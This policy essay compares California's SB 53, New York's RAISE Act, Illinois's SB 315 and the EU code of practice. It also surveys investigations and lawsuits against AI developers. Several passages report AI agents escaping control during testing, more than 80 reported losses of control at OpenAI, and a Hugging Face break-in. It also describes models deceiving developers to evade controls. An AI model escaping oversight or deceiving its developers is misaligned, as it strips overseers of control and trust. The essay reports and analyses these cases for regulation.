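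SB 53 also sets a deadline, which the Seoul commitments did not. A developer must publish a report on a new frontier model before or when it deploys the model, and the report can be part of a system card. A large developer's report must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Access given mainly to develop or evaluate a model is exempt. A company could try to claim this exemption for an "experimental" launch like Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it would struggle to argue that a free public app was mainly for development or evaluation.

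Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow, and mostly requires that somebody has died or been hurt, or that a catastrophe has killed or seriously injured more than 50 people or caused over $1 billion in damage. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

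The state concluded that the Hugging Face break-in did not meet this threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). An earlier draft of the law might have covered more incidents. Before the bill passed, legislators limited some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

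Wiener now thinks that settling for the narrower law was a mistake. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but a month after disclosing the break-in it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) quotes the company as wanting the law to "be amended to expand safeguards".

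Only the state's Attorney General can sue for penalties under the Act. Each penalty depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million. Staff who assess or manage critical risks can report a suspected violation to the Attorney General, and the company may not punish them for it.

### One skipped test, with and without the law

Suppose Norvale, the invented developer, earned $800 million last year. Its framework promises that an outside evaluator will test whether each new model can break into a defended network before release. In March a rival announces a launch, and Norvale releases its own model without the test.

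If the promise were only a pledge, nobody could penalise Norvale just for skipping the test. Other consequences would depend on who noticed. A watchdog might complain, legislators might write a letter, and a large customer might ask questions. The FTC could bring a deception case if Norvale had misled consumers about something that affected their choices.

Under SB 53, skipping the promised test is a violation, whether or not the model turns out to be dangerous or any consumer relied on the promise. Norvale must also publish its report by the day of release. If it admits that there was no test, it gives the Attorney General evidence of the violation. If it omits the subject, the report is incomplete. If it claims that the evaluator ran the test, it commits a second violation, because the law forbids materially false statements about compliance.

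Norvale might still think the risk worth taking. Two violations would cost it at most $2 million, or 0.25% of its annual revenue, while a late launch would cost it $3.3 million if it lost even 5% of one month's revenue. The Act's penalty section also doesn't let California take the model off the market, so the state would need another law to do that.

Norvale could also have dropped the test from its framework before the launch. It would have had to publish and justify the change within 30 days, but customers would already have been using the model by then. It is unclear under the law whether a change takes effect before it is published. But if Norvale's framework also promised 90 days' notice of any change, as its rewritten pledge did, dropping the test overnight would itself break the framework. A company can therefore choose to use SB 53 to limit its own freedom to drop commitments.

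### New York and Illinois

Two more states have passed similar laws, both of which take effect in January 2027. They are New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes all three laws as using the same core template.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
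|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Usual deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Annual independent audit | No | No | Yes, from January 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats |

New York and Illinois also make large developers register, name a contact and help pay for the regulator's work, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026).

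The important addition is a yearly audit. According to the Illinois Senate Democrats, an independent firm must check whether the developer has complied with the law, and the developer must publish the report with sensitive parts removed. The White House Accord has no such duty to publish. In Norvale's case, an auditor would ask for the test results and discover that there weren't any, so the state would no longer depend on a whistleblower.

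If auditors still have no agreed methods by 2028, two of them could examine the same company and reach different conclusions.

### The EU's code of practice

The EU passed the AI Act first and then offered companies a voluntary way to comply. Since August 2025 the Act has required providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", but it gives few details on how to do this. Independent experts therefore drafted a code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

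A company that signs the code can show that it complies with the Act by following the code. A company that refuses must still obey the Act and satisfy the Commission in some other way. Refusing to sign therefore benefits a company much less than it did at Seoul, where companies that didn't sign took on no obligations.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the first to sign. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, citing legal uncertainty and measures that went beyond the Act. The leading Chinese developers were also missing from the first list of signatories.

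The safety chapter is more specific than SB 53. It names four risks that every signatory with a sufficiently powerful model must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. For each, the company must define measurable tiers of risk and decide which it will accept. It sends its framework to the Commission but doesn't always have to publish the full text, so Mistral may have given regulators a framework that the public has never seen.

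Signatories also agree to report serious cybersecurity breaches involving their models within five days of learning of them. This commitment could cover a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, which fell outside California's definition.

The Commission waited a year for its enforcement powers, which took effect on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported that month. For Norvale, 3% would be $24 million, compared with $1 million for a single violation in California. A large developer may worry more about having a model kept out of Europe than about either fine.

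### Did OpenAI break SB 53?

The first public accusation under SB 53 came in February 2026, within six weeks of the law taking effect. The Midas Project, the watchdog that had graded the Seoul signatories, said OpenAI had broken its own framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, the coding model that Representative Casar later asked about. OpenAI had rated the model High for cybersecurity but allegedly released it without the safeguards against misbehaviour that this rating required.

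OpenAI replied that the requirement did not apply, because the model could not work alone for long periods. But it conceded that its framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the model's system card, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode responded, "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". The Midas Project added that OpenAI should have settled any doubt before the release.

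SB 53 excuses statements made in good faith, but not a failure to follow the framework, so an honest misreading might not protect OpenAI. A court would first have to decide what the framework required. It might also have to decide whether the system card explained the old rule or created a new one, because a company must publish the text of any material change and justify it.

The watchdog's later allegation is simpler. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI said it would assess each new model in four risk categories and assign it one of three tiers in each. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the system cards for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra contain no such tiers. OpenAI had instead rated both models under its older Preparedness Framework. But according to The Midas Project, that framework does not assess loss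 of control, which the summer's incidents had made the most urgent danger.

OpenAI says it is "confident" that it complies with the law. It could argue that it assigned the tiers privately, but SB 53 requires the published report to summarise the results of assessments made under the framework. The missing tiers are therefore a stronger case against OpenAI than its handling of GPT-5.3-Codex, since anyone can check whether a system card contains them.

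In February the Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating. A lack of expertise may be part of the difficulty. Attorney General Rob Bonta had planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" to help enforce the state's new laws, according to Hirst and Hossain in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*.

### Investigations and lawsuits

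Most official action so far rests on older or broader laws than SB 53.

| Action | Legal basis | Latest step by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The Midas Project's accusations against OpenAI | SB 53 | OpenAI denies them; no announced penalty |
| Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman | Deceptive practices, negligence, product liability, nuisance | Filed on 1 June |
| FTC demands to Anthropic and OpenAI | Federal ban on unfair or deceptive practices | Investigation under way |
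| Lawsuit by Public Citizen and others against five companies | California's law on unfair business practices | Filed on 12 November |
| California's lawsuit against OpenAI | Unfair competition and public nuisance | Filed on 16 November |
| European Commission's inquiries into Anthropic and OpenAI | EU AI Act | Formal investigations planned |

The FTC confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed both companies in an investigation that began over the summer. CBS News reported that the FTC wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. The agency then demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and according to Axios, people at other AI companies received similar demands. Unlike a legislator's letter, these demands can be enforced in court if a company doesn't comply. An investigation does not mean the FTC has found that anyone broke the law.

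State officials also began with letters. On 4 August the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) wrote to OpenAI on behalf of 15 states about the Hugging Face break-in, and suggested that the company might have violated consumer protection and privacy laws. California Attorney General Bonta announced an investigative subpoena to OpenAI (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026) and sued less than seven weeks later.

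Florida filed its lawsuit before the break-in, over the harm ChatGPT allegedly does to its users. The suit has ten counts, and Florida is seeking up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026).

Bonta's central claim is that OpenAI's safety practices did not match its public assurances. According to the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI told the public that it tested dangerous models under strict control and constant oversight. Bonta alleges that the company ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped, failed to follow its own internal policies, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. He also says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages.

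OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The gap could be especially damaging, though it doesn't prove deception, since many of the undisclosed incidents may have been trivial. The higher figure came out through a subpoena rather than voluntary disclosure.

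The suit asks for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a court treated each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be $400,000. But California courts can instead count individual misleading communications, and counting that way led to a penalty of about $302 million in a case about Johnson & Johnson's pelvic mesh implants. The state also asks for a court order to end the alleged nuisance. That order could matter more than the money if it set conditions for testing, because SB 53 sets none.

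The front page of California's complaint named unfair competition and nuisance law, not SB 53. The break-in was not a reportable incident under SB 53, while unfair competition law covers any business that misleads the public. In 2023, Kelley Drye had suggested much the same route for enforcing the White House commitments.

Four days earlier, Public Citizen and other groups had sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that the groups want a court to halt further development. Claims Journal reported that they cite statements by the companies' own leaders about the danger to humanity. The groups face a harder task than Bonta because private plaintiffs under this law have to show that they lost money or property, and a judge may hesitate to stop an entire industry over harm that has mostly not happened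 yet.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act doesn't cover the incidents, because it exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. That argument looks stronger for OpenAI's unreleased model than for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also involved in the break-in, because OpenAI had released Sol as a preview in June.

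### Congress and the state laws

Congress had not passed a comparable law by early December. On 29 September, the day the companies signed the White House Accord, one senator blocked quick passage of a bill on safety reviews. The Senate can pass a bill this way only if nobody objects. The sponsors can still seek an ordinary vote, but they usually need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate.

An older bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, is an example of what compulsory review could involve. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced it in September 2025. Developers would have to submit advanced systems to a testing programme at the Department of Energy, and could not deploy them without taking part. Violators would pay at least $1 million for each day they kept an untested model on sale, whereas under SB 53 Norvale would pay $1 million however long the violation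 lasted.

OpenAI backs another federal proposal, the FRONTIER bill. A company that already pays for testing gains if its rivals have to pay as well, and it might also prefer one federal law to several state ones, so a developer's support doesn't show that a bill is weak. This and other bills can be usefully judged against a letter that 20 organisations sent to Senate leaders in September. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and its co-signatories asked for binding standards set by government rather than the companies, compulsory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further.

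In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years, but the Senate removed the measure from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1. That December, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, but KPMG (2026) warns companies that some of these laws may face challenges. California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, so a weak federal law could leave the state with less regulation than it has now.

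Companies reasonably object to following different rules in each state, but the three frontier laws are similar enough that a developer could meet most of their requirements by following the strictest, for example by reporting every incident within 72 hours. KPMG thinks the state laws could become a de facto national standard. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* also describes a consensus forming around published safety frameworks, even though the federal government has actively opposed state regulation.

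### Do these laws reward vague policies?

A law that punishes companies for breaking their own policies gives them a reason to promise less. Tyler Johnston, the founder of The Midas Project, told Forlini, "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are." If Norvale's framework had promised only "appropriate steps to assess cyber risk", Norvale could have skipped the network test without breaking the law.

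OpenAI's two disputes support this worry. OpenAI could say that critics had misread its framework when it was unclear, but once it published a clear system of tiers, a watchdog could check the system cards and see that the tiers were missing. A lawyer comparing the two disputes would conclude that publishing clear tiers was a mistake.

Companies wrote vague frameworks before anyone could penalise them. Most of the thresholds in the 2025 frameworks were hard to measure, and Google DeepMind had softened its policy seven months before SB 53 passed. Less than two months after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, but it blamed competition and the lack of effective regulation. A $1 million penalty is probably too small to have driven such decisions, and it is also too small to make a rich company keep an expensive promise.

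The law can also make policies more exact. OpenAI wrote its tiers into a document meant to show how it met California's SB 53 and the EU's code, and its four categories are the four risks named in the code. OpenAI seems to have made this specific promise to meet a request in a regulator's document. SB 53 requires a company only to describe how it "approaches" thresholds, which it can do in general terms.

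The incentive exists, but its effect depends on how much a company is free to leave out. The proposed remedies all reduce that freedom. Binding government standards would do so most directly, and would also cover companies that promise nothing. But if a legislature had written particular tests into a statute in 2025, the statute might now require tests that no longer suit current models.

Illinois's audits could reveal that a company skipped a test, but for a promise to take "appropriate steps", an auditor could do little more than confirm that the company took some steps. Audits work best if someone else first decides what a framework must contain. The EU's code comes closest to this. It requires measurable tiers for named risks, and although each company proposes its own measurements, the Commission can challenge poor ones. The code is also easier to revise than a statute.

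California could borrow that approach. By 1 January 2027, its Department of Technology must recommend whether to update SB 53's definitions of the models and developers it covers. The law doesn't require the department to consider what a framework should promise, so legislators would have to consider that themselves.
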